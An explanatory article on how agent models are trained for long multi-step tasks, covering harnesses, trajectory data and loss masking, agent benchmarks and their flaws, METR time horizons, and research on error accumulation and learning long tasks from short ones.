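# Training language models for long agent tasks: the data required and how it differs from instruction tuning

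## What is an agent model, and why train one separately from a chat model?

An agent model is a language model trained to work through a task in many steps. It acts through software tools, reads the result of each action and acts again until the task ends. A chat model learns mainly to answer a message with one good reply. The two usually share a network design and a long, expensive first phase of training, and one model can do both jobs. They differ in the data developers train them on afterwards, little of which is public. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang et al., 2026) notes that the paper on DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, is more than 50 pages long but covers the training data in two paragraphs.

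### The agent loop

Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, once had a small fault in its login code that made it query the database even when the visitor had supplied no username. Suppose a developer writes a test that passes only if such a login makes no query. The test fails, and the developer asks an agent to fix the code.

A language model can only produce text, so it needs a program around it, called the harness, to carry out the actions it requests. The harness sends the model the developer's request and a description of the available tools, here one for running commands and one for editing files. In the first turn, the model outputs a command that runs the test. The harness executes it and sends back the error message, which is the first observation. In the second turn, the model requests the file that contains the login function, and the harness returns its text. In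 the third, the model edits the file, writing two lines that make the function stop immediately if the username or password is missing. In the fourth, it runs the test again, along with the other login tests in case the fix broke something else. All the tests pass, the model writes a closing message without a tool call, and the harness ends the loop. This run is invented, but the bug and the fix are real, and both appear in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

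Before each turn, the model reads the whole record so far, or as much of it as the harness keeps. If it had opened the wrong file in the second turn, every later step would have started from that mistake. The complete record is called a trajectory, and trajectories are the main data used to train agents.

Harnesses range from simple to elaborate, and Terminus 2 is one of the simpler ones. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes how it gives the model a single terminal window to type keystrokes into. At each step, the model receives the screen's contents and replies in a fixed format with an analysis, a plan, the next commands and a mark for whether the task is complete. Other developers add search tools, stored notes or helper agents. All of this, including the prompts, is scaffolding, which means anything that changes what the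 model can do without changing its weights.

### The stages of training

In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text and code. The Chinese company Moonshot AI pre-trained its 2025 model Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a smaller, selected body of data, which for a future agent might include a lot of code and long documents.

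In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce chosen outputs token by token. Instruction tuning is SFT on requests paired with good replies, and it produces a chat model. SFT on trajectories teaches the model to produce the next action given everything that came before it. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns from its own attempts rather than from example outputs. A verifier, such as a test suite, scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely.

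### What counts as long

In *AgentTuning* (2023), an early attempt to teach general agent skills by SFT, Zeng, Liu and colleagues collected 1,866 successful or nearly successful trajectories, which averaged 5.24 turns. The longest kind, chores in a simulated household, averaged 13.5 turns. They trained with a sequence length of 4,096 tokens, while Raoof and colleagues used 32,768 in their 2026 data experiments. Longer sequences also affect how developers design the model. In *Kimi K2* (2025), the Kimi Team reports choosing 64 attention heads, the components that relate tokens to one another, because using 128 would increase the computation needed to run the model on a 128,000-token sequence by 83%.

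Turns and tokens measure the record, though, and a clumsy agent can fill a long record with an easy job. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by human working time instead. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, at which an agent should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Each AI agent then makes six attempts per task. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which in simplified form is

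P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the probability is one half. That does not make every task of that length a coin toss. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

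Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best public models had horizons of about an hour and horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. The tasks have since begun to be too easy to measure the best models reliably. In May 2026 METR warned on its standing page that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable on its current task set. In November METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that model abilities relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

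A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. "Long-horizon" refers to this dependence between steps, which training on single replies leaves out.

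The time-horizon estimates are imprecise. In January, METR (2026) estimated the error at about a factor of two in each direction and reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires looking at a screen. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for the AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. More importantly for the question of training, METR tests each model with a scaffold that it picks and adjusts for that model on a small set of practice tasks. A rising horizon shows that the combination is improving, but cannot by itself show how much of the gain came from training.

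### The benchmarks

Most research on agent training reports scores on a few shared sets of tasks. Four of them recur.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What one task asks for | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | Repair a real fault in a Python project, such as the Django login query, given only the issue text and the code as it stood before the fix | Tests that the model never sees: some that the fault made fail, and others that must keep passing |
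| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | Finish a job at the command line, such as setting up a server that publishes whatever files a user sends to it | A test suite run on the finished environment |
| GAIA | 466 | Find a fact that takes research, such as the enrolment figure on a US government website for a particular clinical trial on acne | A match with a short reference answer |
| WebArena | 812 | Use working copies of websites, for example to plan a short driving route around Pittsburgh's art museums and save it in an online code repository | The right answer, or the right final state of the sites |

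SWE-bench Verified is harder than the Django run above because its tests are hidden, whereas the agent in that run had a failing test to work from. The hidden tests also make the benchmark less reliable, because they can reject correct repairs. OpenAI had engineers review 138 of the 500 problems, ones that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. Leakage is a second problem, because the projects and their fixes are public. Every leading model that OpenAI probed could reproduce some fixes or problem details. While working on another Django task, GPT-5.2 recalled from the release notes a parameter that the tests required but the issue text did not explicitly request. In February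 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro. It later withdrew that recommendation too, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the Pro tasks are broken.

These faults matter less when researchers test the same model before and after agent training, because a broken test counts against both versions and a fix memorised in pre-training helps both. Comparing models from different companies is riskier, since one may have been trained on more of the answers.

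### The two cases

The argument for training an agent model separately is that pre-training gives a model knowledge of code but few examples of how programmers work. A public code repository holds the finished repair and perhaps some discussion of it, but seldom the commands the programmer tried first, the files they opened for nothing, or the error messages that changed their plan. *Kimi K2* describes multi-step reasoning, long-term planning and tool use as "rare in natural data and costly to scale". Pi and colleagues add that real human sessions are hard to capture, and that generating them with a model is expensive because every task needs a fresh environment and many turns.

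Instruction tuning does not fill the gap, and may teach habits that interfere with agent work. Its examples end with the reply, so a chat model can do its job by explaining convincingly how to fix the login function, even if the explanation is wrong. The data doesn't train it to run the test, notice that it still fails and try something else. Benchmark scores are consistent with this explanation: Pi and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B, a general open-weight model from Alibaba, solved 3.4% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and 27.4% after they fine-tuned it mostly on terminal trajectories.

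The argument against separate training is that a capable general model already has most of what an agent needs, and that good tools and prompts will bring it out. The first popular agents worked this way. AutoGPT and BabyAGI, both from 2023, were programs wrapped around existing models, with no new training. Early training results also offer this view some support. Zeng and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models made far fewer elementary mistakes, such as badly formatted actions, repeated outputs and refusals to answer. They concluded that the underlying model already had the ability. If so, a harness that repairs bad formatting and interrupts repetition might recover part of the same gain without the expense of training.

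*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, a general model, solved 21 of 36 Terminal-Bench tasks (58%) in unmodified Terminus 2. That is about twice the rate of the specially trained 32-billion-parameter model on the full set. A team that relies on scaffolding can also switch to a better general model when one appears, whereas a team with its own agent model has to train again. Switching still takes work, because Pi and colleagues observe that effective scaffolds often suit one particular model and take a lot of engineering. They expect elaborate scaffolds to matter less as models improve.

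GPT-5.5 is weak evidence for either side, because a general model may also have had agent training. Pi and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the developers that have worked to improve their underlying models for terminal use, and the data behind that work is largely secret. A high score in a plain harness could mean that a broadly capable model needs no special training, or that it has already had plenty. Distinguishing between these explanations requires experiments that use the same starting model, vary the training and the scaffolding independently, and put equal effort into each.

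## How does an agent trajectory differ from an instruction-tuning example?

The Django login bug could appear in either kind of training set. As an instruction-tuning example, it takes two messages. A user asks how to stop a login function from querying the database when nobody has supplied a username, and the reply explains the two-line fix. The request might take 60 tokens and the reply 240.

The same repair can take many turns as a trajectory, especially if the agent gets only the issue text and no failing test. The 25-turn run described below is invented, but its length is ordinary. In *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026), two large models attempted repairs from four public task sets, and most of the successful attempts took between 20 and 60 turns.

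### The parts of a 25-turn repair

The record opens with text that the model did not write. System instructions describe the job and the rules of the harness, and a tool list gives each tool's name and arguments. *SWE-Master* has one tool for shell commands, one for viewing and editing files, and one for submitting the finished repair. The task description, in this case the issue, follows the tool list.

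Each turn then adds the model's reasoning, an action and the resulting observation, in that order. The reasoning might be that the query probably comes from the code that looks up users, and the action is a tool call in a fixed format.

In turns 1 to 8 the agent looks for the right code. In turn 3 it asks for a file that does not exist, gets an error message, and lists the directory to find the correct path. By turn 12 it has a short script that reproduces the fault by attempting a login without a username and counting the database queries. In turn 13 it adds the check at the top of the login function. The script now reports no queries, but in turn 15 some existing tests fail. Django lets a project identify its users by email address, and the function copies that address into the username only after the new check, so the check finds no username and exits. The agent reads the failing test,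 moves the check below that step in turn 17, and the tests pass in turn 19. In the last six turns it runs a wider set of tests, deletes its script, reviews the changes and submits.

An instruction-tuning example would normally contain only the two corrected lines, while the trajectory also includes the mistyped path, the misplaced check and the evidence that showed each was wrong.

### The loss for each

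SFT minimises the same kind of quantity on both examples. If x is the request and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the reply, the loss is

L(reply) = −Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token after reading everything before it. A token that the model already expected with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one that it gave a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to bring the sum down.

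For a trajectory, *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) treats each turn as a pair made of a history and a response. The history at turn t is hₜ = (d, y₁, o₁, …, yₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁), where d is the issue, each y is now a whole model output (reasoning plus action) and each o is an observation. Leaving aside how developers average it, the loss is

L(trajectory) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | hₜ)

In practice, developers lay out the whole trajectory as one sequence and multiply each token's loss by a mask, which is 1 for tokens the model should learn to write and 0 for the rest. *AgentBank* (Song, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), an early collection of about 51,000 trajectories, masks out the task instruction and every observation. Chat training commonly masks out the user's message too, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the typical benefit of masking at 5–15% on instruction-following benchmarks.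 The mask switches from 0 to 1 only once in the chat example, at the start of the reply, but 25 times in the repair example.

Tools do not run during SFT. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) explains that in its own training, the recorded tool outputs were already in the context. A model learning turn 14 therefore always sees the teacher's first 13 turns rather than its own, which is one reason errors can accumulate when it later works alone.

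### How much of a trajectory carries training signal

The figures in this table are illustrative and belong to the invented repair.

| Part of the run | Turns | Model's tokens (in the loss) | Other tokens (masked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, tool list, issue | before turn 1 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Finding the code | 1–8 | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| Reproducing the fault | 9–12 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| First edit and failing tests | 13–16 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
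| Corrected edit | 17–19 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Final check and submission | 20–25 | 1,200 | 5,500 |
| Total | 25 | 6,000 | 30,000 |

Only a sixth of the trajectory's 36,000 tokens count towards the loss, compared with four-fifths of the chat example's 300. The trajectory still has 25 times as many trained tokens (6,000 against 240). But the model also has to process the masked text, so it processes six tokens for every trained token, compared with 1.25 in the chat example.

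The share of text written by the model varies widely in real trajectories, and a sixth is towards the low end. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, found that observations made up about 84% of an average turn in SWE-agent, an open-source coding harness, compared with 82% in the invented run. The model's share is higher in *Open-SWE-Traces* (Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026), a release of 207,489 coding trajectories in which the model writes about 270 tokens per turn. Kumar and Pandey (2026), in *TurnCost*, measured the observations in 600 of these trajectories and found a median of only 118 to 286 tokens, depending on the model and harness, though a few very long ones raise the mean to roughly 450. Together, these figures imply that the model wrote a little over a third of the text in its turns. The share is higher when the harness truncates long outputs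 or the model reasons at length.

### Why observations stay out of the loss

The test output in turn 15 came from Django's test program. A working agent has to read such output but never has to write it, so learning to predict it seems like wasted effort and can also do harm. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trains agents to query databases, and its observations contain raw database rows. A model rewarded for predicting those rows would memorise the contents of particular databases. Masked rows stay in the context, so the model can still use them to choose its next query.

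The argument is strongest in RL. When an attempt succeeds, RL makes the tokens in it more likely, and without a mask these would include whatever error messages happened to appear along the way. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in RL, calls the result "nonsense gradients dressed up as learning". It recommends building the mask segment by segment as the trajectory grows, with automatic checks that the mask and the tokens line up. Song, Huang and colleagues mask observations in both SFT and RL. (The term has a second meaning: Lindenbauer and colleagues use "observation masking" for replacing old observations with a placeholder while the agent is running, to save money. That removes them from the context, which loss masking does not.)

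The case for masking observation tokens in SFT is weaker than its near-universal use suggests. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, gave these tokens a weight λ in the loss. A weight of 0 is the usual mask, and a weight of 1 counts them equally with the model's own tokens. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with each setting on the same 50,000 terminal trajectories, in which observations made up about 45% of the tokens. All the models then went through the same RL on 2,392 other tasks, with observations masked as usual.

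After SFT alone, unmasking brought no gain on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The 4B model solved 4.4% of tasks in a single attempt without the mask and 4.5% with it, and the 8B model did slightly worse without it. After RL, the unmasked 4B model reached 7.2%, against 5.6% for the masked one. The unmasked 8B model solved fewer tasks in a single attempt than the masked one (11.0% against 12.3%) but more tasks at least once in 16 attempts (27.0% against 23.6%). The clearest gain came on 225 code-editing tasks of a kind absent from the training, where the 4B model solved 13.9% in a single attempt without the mask and 9.7% with it.

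Zhang and colleagues attribute this to ordinary masking making their models worse than the original Qwen models at predicting what a command would produce, which is useful knowledge when choosing a command. Training on observations first and actions afterwards did not bring the same benefit, so the model seems to need to learn both together. The evidence covers two small models, and the error estimates reflect repeated attempts by each trained model, not repeated training runs. It is enough to make λ worth testing for a developer who plans RL after SFT. It does not affect the case for masking in RL, where the model would otherwise get credit for text it did not choose.

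### Masking the model's own mistakes

Some developers also mask part of what the model wrote. In turn 3 the teacher asked for a file that does not exist, and plain SFT would train the student to make the same mistake. *SWE-Lego* (2026) searches the observations for error messages and removes the loss from the response that caused each one. The faulty call stays in the context, so the student still learns to list the directory after seeing the error. The masking raised performance by more than 2 points. *daVinci-Env* (2026) and *Let It Flow* (2025) use similar rules.

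A rule based on error messages can remove clumsy tool use, but it can't detect a bad idea such as the misplaced check in turn 13. The edit itself produced no error message, and *SWE-Lego* deliberately exempts errors that come from reproducing a bug or running tests. The student therefore learns to put the check in the wrong place as well as to move it.

Throwing out every trajectory that contains a mistake would avoid the problem, but it would also remove the examples of recovery. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026), a study of agents that analyse satellite and aerial images, compared the options using 1,200 trajectories for each. The model trained on successful runs that included failures and recoveries made fewer erroneous calls and completed more tasks than the model trained on error-free expert runs, even before the errors were masked.

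### Dependence, correctness and cost

A developer can shuffle instruction examples freely because each request contains what its reply needs, but the turns of a repair only make sense in order. Moving the check in turn 17 is the right action because of the test failure in turn 15, which depends on the edit in turn 13. The 25 turns are also less useful than 25 independent examples because they all concern one bug in one project.

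The two kinds of data are also judged by different standards. Song, Xiong and colleagues describe instruction tuning as a way to align models with human preferences, and a chat reply often counts as good because a person, or a model standing in for one, would prefer it. A code repair can be checked by running tests, and *SWE-Master* uses the same two kinds of test as SWE-bench Verified. These tests check only the final code, so they cannot show which of the 25 turns were sensible.

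The two kinds of data overlap. A maths answer in an instruction set can also be checked, and large trajectory collections often include failed attempts. Of the trajectories that Ahmad and colleagues released, 65,244 (31%) solved their issue, although the paper gives a pass rate of 40.6%.

A single model call can produce an instruction-tuning example, but a coding trajectory needs a working copy of the project with all its dependencies, a model call for every turn, and usually several attempts. Song, Huang and colleagues used about 13,000 container images, which are packaged copies of such environments, and ran the agent on each issue between 3 and 12 times. Much of the output is then discarded. Zeng and colleagues started with 35,341 task instructions and ended up with 1,866 trajectories in their 2023 set, or about 5%. Most of the loss came from one web-browsing source, where they kept 122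 out of 23,378. They kept about 15% from the other sources.

### Reliance on a harness

An instruction-tuning example needs little formatting beyond speaker labels, while a trajectory contains many details specific to one harness, such as tool names, the call format and the method for truncating long outputs. The training data for *ZGCM-1* (2026), an open model for mathematics and search, was designed to match the setting where the model would later run, including the system instructions, tool definitions and placement of observations.

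Ahmad and colleagues measured the effect of switching harnesses between training and testing. They trained models on trajectories from either OpenHands or SWE-agent and tested them in both. Switching harnesses lowered scores in every comparison, by 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They conclude that training in SWE-agent transfers better. Their figures support this on a benchmark of several programming languages, but on SWE-bench Verified the SWE-agent models' scores fell more. Scores before the switch ranged from about 43% to 60%, so most of the skill carried over in both cases.

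Differences in format also make it hard to combine collections. Song, Ramaneti and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Data Protocol*, proposed a common format to solve this. Every trajectory becomes an identifier, some optional details about its origin, and an alternating list of actions and observations. The format allows five kinds of entry:

- An API action is a call to a named tool with its arguments, such as opening a web page.
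- A code action holds code to run and the language it is in.
- A message action is plain text from the agent to the user.
- A text observation holds text and a label for its source, either the user or the environment.
- A web observation holds the state of a page: its address, its HTML, an outline of its elements and sometimes a screenshot.

API and code actions can also include a written explanation, which contains the reasoning. The source label prevents a common confusion between program output and user messages. Code-Feedback, a coding dataset, labels every message as coming from either the user or the assistant, so a program's output appears as a user message. The protocol relabels it as coming from the environment. A script for each harness then converts the common format into training text, so the same code action becomes a Python call in OpenHands and takes a different form in SWE-agent.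 These scripts average about 77 lines and don't need to change when a new dataset is added.

### How long existing agent data is

In this format, the user's request counts as an observation and a written reply counts as an action. An ordinary instruction example is therefore a valid trajectory with one round, and much of the public data labeled as agent data is not much longer. Song, Ramaneti and colleagues converted 13 existing datasets and reported their size, average length and mix of actions.

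| Dataset | Main content | Trajectories | Average rounds | API / code / message actions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca AgentInstruct | Synthetic tool-use instructions | 1,046,100 | 1.3 | 0 / 15 / 85 |
| Synatra | Synthetic web steps | 99,900 | 1.0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Code-Feedback | Coding with run results | 66,400 | 4.0 | 0 / 58 / 42 |
| Nebius SWE-agent | Software repair | 13,400 | 16.2 | 67 / 27 / 6 |
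| Go-Browse | Web browsing | 9,500 | 3.9 | 70 / 0 / 30 |
| CodeActInstruct | Coding and tools | 7,100 | 4.0 | 0 / 65 / 35 |
| SWE-smith | Repair of artificial bugs | 5,000 | 26.8 | 56 / 40 / 4 |
| NNetNav-live | Web browsing | 5,000 | 8.2 | 80 / 0 / 20 |
| NNetNav-wa | Web browsing | 4,200 | 10.1 | 89 / 0 / 11 |
| AgentInstruct (Zeng and colleagues) | Mixed | 1,900 | 8.2 | 64 / 10 / 26 |
| Mind2Web | Human web browsing | 1,000 | 9.7 | 90 / 0 / 10 |
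| SWE-Gym | Software repair | 500 | 19.7 | 61 / 25 / 14 |
| OpenHands feedback | Mixed | 200 | 18.3 | 11 / 73 / 16 |

The paper's overall average of 10.1 rounds weights the 13 datasets equally. Weighted by the number of trajectories, the average is about 1.8. Orca AgentInstruct makes up 83% of the collection, and 85% of its actions are plain messages. The four datasets that average more than 15 rounds together contribute 1.5% of the trajectories.

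Song, Ramaneti and colleagues changed the collection's proportions for training. They sampled one in a thousand examples from Orca AgentInstruct and one in a hundred from Synatra, and used SWE-Gym three times. They trained the coding agents, whose results improved on several benchmarks, on about 30,000 samples drawn from the collection's 1.3 million trajectories.

Trajectory length also depends on how a dataset's compiler divides the data. Mind2Web averages 9.7 rounds here, but exactly 1 in the version that Zeng and colleagues used, because they split each browsing session into single steps. The amount of written reasoning varies just as much. In most of the datasets, almost every tool call comes with a written explanation, but only 42% do in SWE-Gym and none do in Mind2Web, which records what people did on websites without their reasons.

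More recent coding trajectories are much longer. Those from Ahmad and colleagues average between 58 and 131 turns, depending on the harness and on whether the model reasons before acting. In both harnesses, the trajectories with reasoning have over a third fewer turns, so even among real agent runs, a higher turn count can mean more trial and error on the same kind of task.

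## Can a model learn long tasks from short ones?

Long trajectories are expensive to produce, so developers would like to train models on short tasks and let them combine what they have learned. Although a long repair consists of the same searches, edits and test runs as a short one, knowing each step does not guarantee that a model can put many of them together, and small errors add up.

### How errors accumulate

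If each turn succeeds independently with probability p, and a single failure ruins the task, then a task of T turns succeeds with probability p^T. At 99% per turn, a 25-turn repair succeeds 78% of the time and a 100-turn repair 37%. The coding trajectories that Ahmad and colleagues released average between 58 and 131 turns, depending on the setting. At the same per-turn accuracy, tasks of those lengths would succeed 56% and 27% of the time.

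Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the longest task that a model completes with success rate s:

T = ln(s) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per turn, a model can complete a 69-turn task half the time. At the same success rate, 99.5% accuracy allows 138 turns and 99.9% allows 693. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the task length, so a gain that looks trivial on a short benchmark can matter a great deal on a long task.

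The formula assumes that p stays constant and that the model never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a very easy task. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

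To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. By turn 100, accuracy had dropped somewhat even with an error-free history, and it dropped further as the share of errors rose. This further drop also occurred in larger models, but was largely absent in models that reason at length before answering.

### Mistakes lead to unfamiliar states

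SFT on a teacher's trajectories can make errors accumulate faster. A student trained on good repairs of the Django login bug might edit the wrong file in turn 5. The teacher never did that, so no training example continues from there, and the student's accuracy could fall far below what it was in training.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell put a bound on the damage in 2010, which *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates. If the student picks a different action from the teacher with probability ε in the states that the teacher visits, its expected extra cost over T steps is, up to a constant, at most

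min(T, εT²)

The square arises because, in the worst case, the student never recovers from its first error. The chance that this error falls on step t is ε(1−ε)^(t−1), and it wastes the remaining T−t+1 steps, including step t itself. With ε at 1%, the student wastes about 3 steps on average in a 25-step task and 11 in a 50-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the waste. If the student recovered immediately after each error, the same error rate would waste an average of a quarter of a step in the shorter task and half a step in the longer one.

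One remedy is to let the student make its own mistakes and have the teacher show what to do next. This is the idea behind DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), a 2011 method that *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) adapts to coding agents. At each turn, the training procedure randomly selects either the student's or the teacher's action to send to the environment, and it selects the student's more often as training progresses. The teacher supplies its own next action in every state, including those reached through the student's actions. A 4-billion-parameter student trained this way solved 27.3% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 22.9% after ordinary SFT. An 8-billion-parameter student solved 29.8%, compared with 23.4% after ordinary SFT.

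Li and colleagues also measured how far the 4B student's token probabilities diverged from the teacher's in the student's own runs. Under SFT the gap narrowed and then widened again as training continued, while under DAgger it stayed narrow. We would expect this if unfamiliar states were part of the problem, but a gain of four to six points suggests that much of the problem has other causes.

In theory, DAgger can reduce the growth of total error with task length from quadratic to linear, but not for every task. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* constructs a worst case in which even a student that can question the teacher does no better than one that only copies it. Expert advice helps little after a mistake that can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a database.

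### When agents repair their mistakes

Most mistakes are less final, and an agent can often undo them after reading the error messages. If it makes an error with probability ε at each step and repairs a share r of its errors, its chance of success over T steps is roughly (1 − ε(1−r))^T. With a 1% error rate and 90% of errors repaired, a 100-step task succeeds about 90% of the time, compared with 37% without repairs.

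*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (Nie, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap between the success rate calculated from single-step accuracy and the rate an agent achieved. Its tasks are chains of table operations, such as sorting or filtering rows. At each step the model chooses between two proposed operations and writes the tool call. Qwen3.8-27B, without extra training, attempted 20 chains of 16 steps. When placed in a correct intermediate state, it chose the right operation 82% of the time over the last 12 steps. At that rate, all 12 choices would be right only 9% of the time, yet the model completed 16 of the 20 chains. Every run included at least one rejected call, after which the model could try again.

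Mistakes do little harm in that environment, because the tools reject a wrong call and leave the tables unchanged. This bears on whether training data should include recoveries. Nie and colleagues trained an 8B model only on correct actions, then forced one rejected call on it after the fourth step of each of 50 chains. The model finished all 50 without another error. Apart from the error message, the situation after a rejected call looks just like the training examples, so the model was still in the kind of situation it had been trained on.

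A bad edit to a program is different because it changes what the agent has to work with afterward. Examples of recovery should be most useful for tasks where mistakes have lasting effects, since error-free demonstrations never show the states those mistakes produce. The satellite-image study described earlier fits this view, because runs with failures and recoveries made better training data than error-free expert runs. Cutting trajectories short can also remove recoveries. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, found that an 8B model had 61 successful attempts involving a recovery when trained on roughly the first 4,000 tokens of each trajectory, and 82 when trained on roughly the first 12,000. Successes without a recovery rose too, from 17 to 29, so the later parts of a trajectory probably teach more than recovery.

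### A model trained from scratch on short tasks

None of this settles whether a model that has seen only short tasks can do long ones. Outsiders can't test this on commercial models because they don't know what long material was in the pre-training data. Men, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, avoided the problem by training small models from random weights on synthetic crafting tasks.

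In one task, the model has to make an item, such as a Star Elixir, from a list of raw materials, some of them useless. A Star Elixir needs a Ruby Matrix and a Unicorn Matrix. A Ruby Matrix needs a Nymph Gel and a Quartz Solution, and a Nymph Gel needs a Mithril Nugget and a Sylph Thread. The prompt doesn't include these recipes, so the model has to learn them in training. The model combines some materials each turn, and fails if it hasn't made the item within 20 turns. Short tasks need 1 to 5 steps, medium ones 6 to 8, and long ones at least 9. The test tasks use new combinations of familiar items.

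The table gives pass@8, the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in eight attempts. This measure is generous, because a model that succeeds one time in five on every task would score about 83%. The percentages in the first column are shares of the available data of each length, not shares of the training mixture. Every model trained for the same number of steps.

| Training data | Short tasks (%) | Middle tasks (%) | Long tasks (%) |
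|---|---|---|---|
| All short | 93.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| All short, 5% of middle | 93.8 | 51.9 | 1.3 |
| All short, 50% of middle | 93.8 | 54.6 | 1.5 |
| All short and middle, 5% of long | 91.3 | 47.3 | 11.5 |
| All short and middle, 50% of long | 98.5 | 90.0 | 78.5 |

The model trained only on short tasks failed all eight attempts at each of 480 long ones. Accumulated error can't explain this. The model solved about 90% of short tasks in single attempts, so if these take three steps on average, its accuracy per step was around 96%. At that accuracy it would solve nearly 80% of seven-step tasks, but it solved less than 1%. It had apparently learned the recipes but not how to trace them back through more levels than its training tasks required.

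A little middle-length data fixed much of this on middle tasks, and ten times as much added almost nothing. It barely helped on long tasks, which needed long examples. How many they needed is less clear, because the 11.5% result looks odd. In single attempts, that model solved 42% of middle tasks, while a model trained on the same short and middle data with no long data solved 88%. It is hard to see why a few long examples should halve the score on middle tasks. With only one result reported per mixture, this may have been an unlucky training run, and 5% of the long data may help more than it appears to.

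The content of the trajectories also made a large difference. Men and colleagues compared a model that outputs each action directly with one that first writes out how the state will change: the goal, its recipe, which ingredients are missing, and how to make those. Writing this out first raised single-attempt success from 89.5% to 98.9% on short tasks, by 39 percentage points on middle-length tasks, and by 46 points on long ones. The model that output actions directly learned faster at first and used fewer tokens, but its success rate levelled off at a lower point. Sinha and colleagues saw a similar contrast in much larger models. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not do even four additions in one turn, whereas R1, its reasoning counterpart, could do more than 100.

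Adding bad trajectories to the training data greatly reduced success. With four good reasoning styles in the data, the model solved 79% of tasks in single attempts, averaged over the three lengths. Mixing in an equal proportion of poor styles cut this to 26%, and success on long tasks to 0.9%. With two parts poor data to one part good, the model solved no long tasks, even in eight attempts, although later RL or distillation could restore some of the ability. In the example of a poor trajectory that Men and colleagues print, the agent picks materials without any reasoning, gets nothing, and is still guessing when it runs out of turns. The experiment therefore shows the harm of imitating an agent that never learns from failure, but it has little bearing on trajectories where the agent notices a mistake and fixes it.

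All of the model's abilities in this toy world come from its training data, so a change in the mixture can be linked to a change in planning. The weakness of the setup is that real agents start from pre-trained models, which have already read proofs, manuals and whole programs, so "only short tasks" describes at most the last stage of their training. The crafting world also has fixed rules, exact goals and no long files to read. Its limit of 20 turns is about the length of the shortest successful coding runs in *SWE-Master*.

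### Starting from a pre-trained model

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*. They used RL to train agents on tasks that had the same rules and reasoning and differed only in the number of actions required. Greater length alone made training unstable, because the agent had more chances to go wrong and it was harder to tell which decisions had led to the reward. Bundling several steps into one action, or dividing the goal into subgoals, made training steadier. Models trained on the shortened tasks also did better on longer versions they had not trained on.

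*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* used Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation as its tasks. Its main model was small (Qwen3-1.7B), according to *horizon length*, an entry in the research index labindex.

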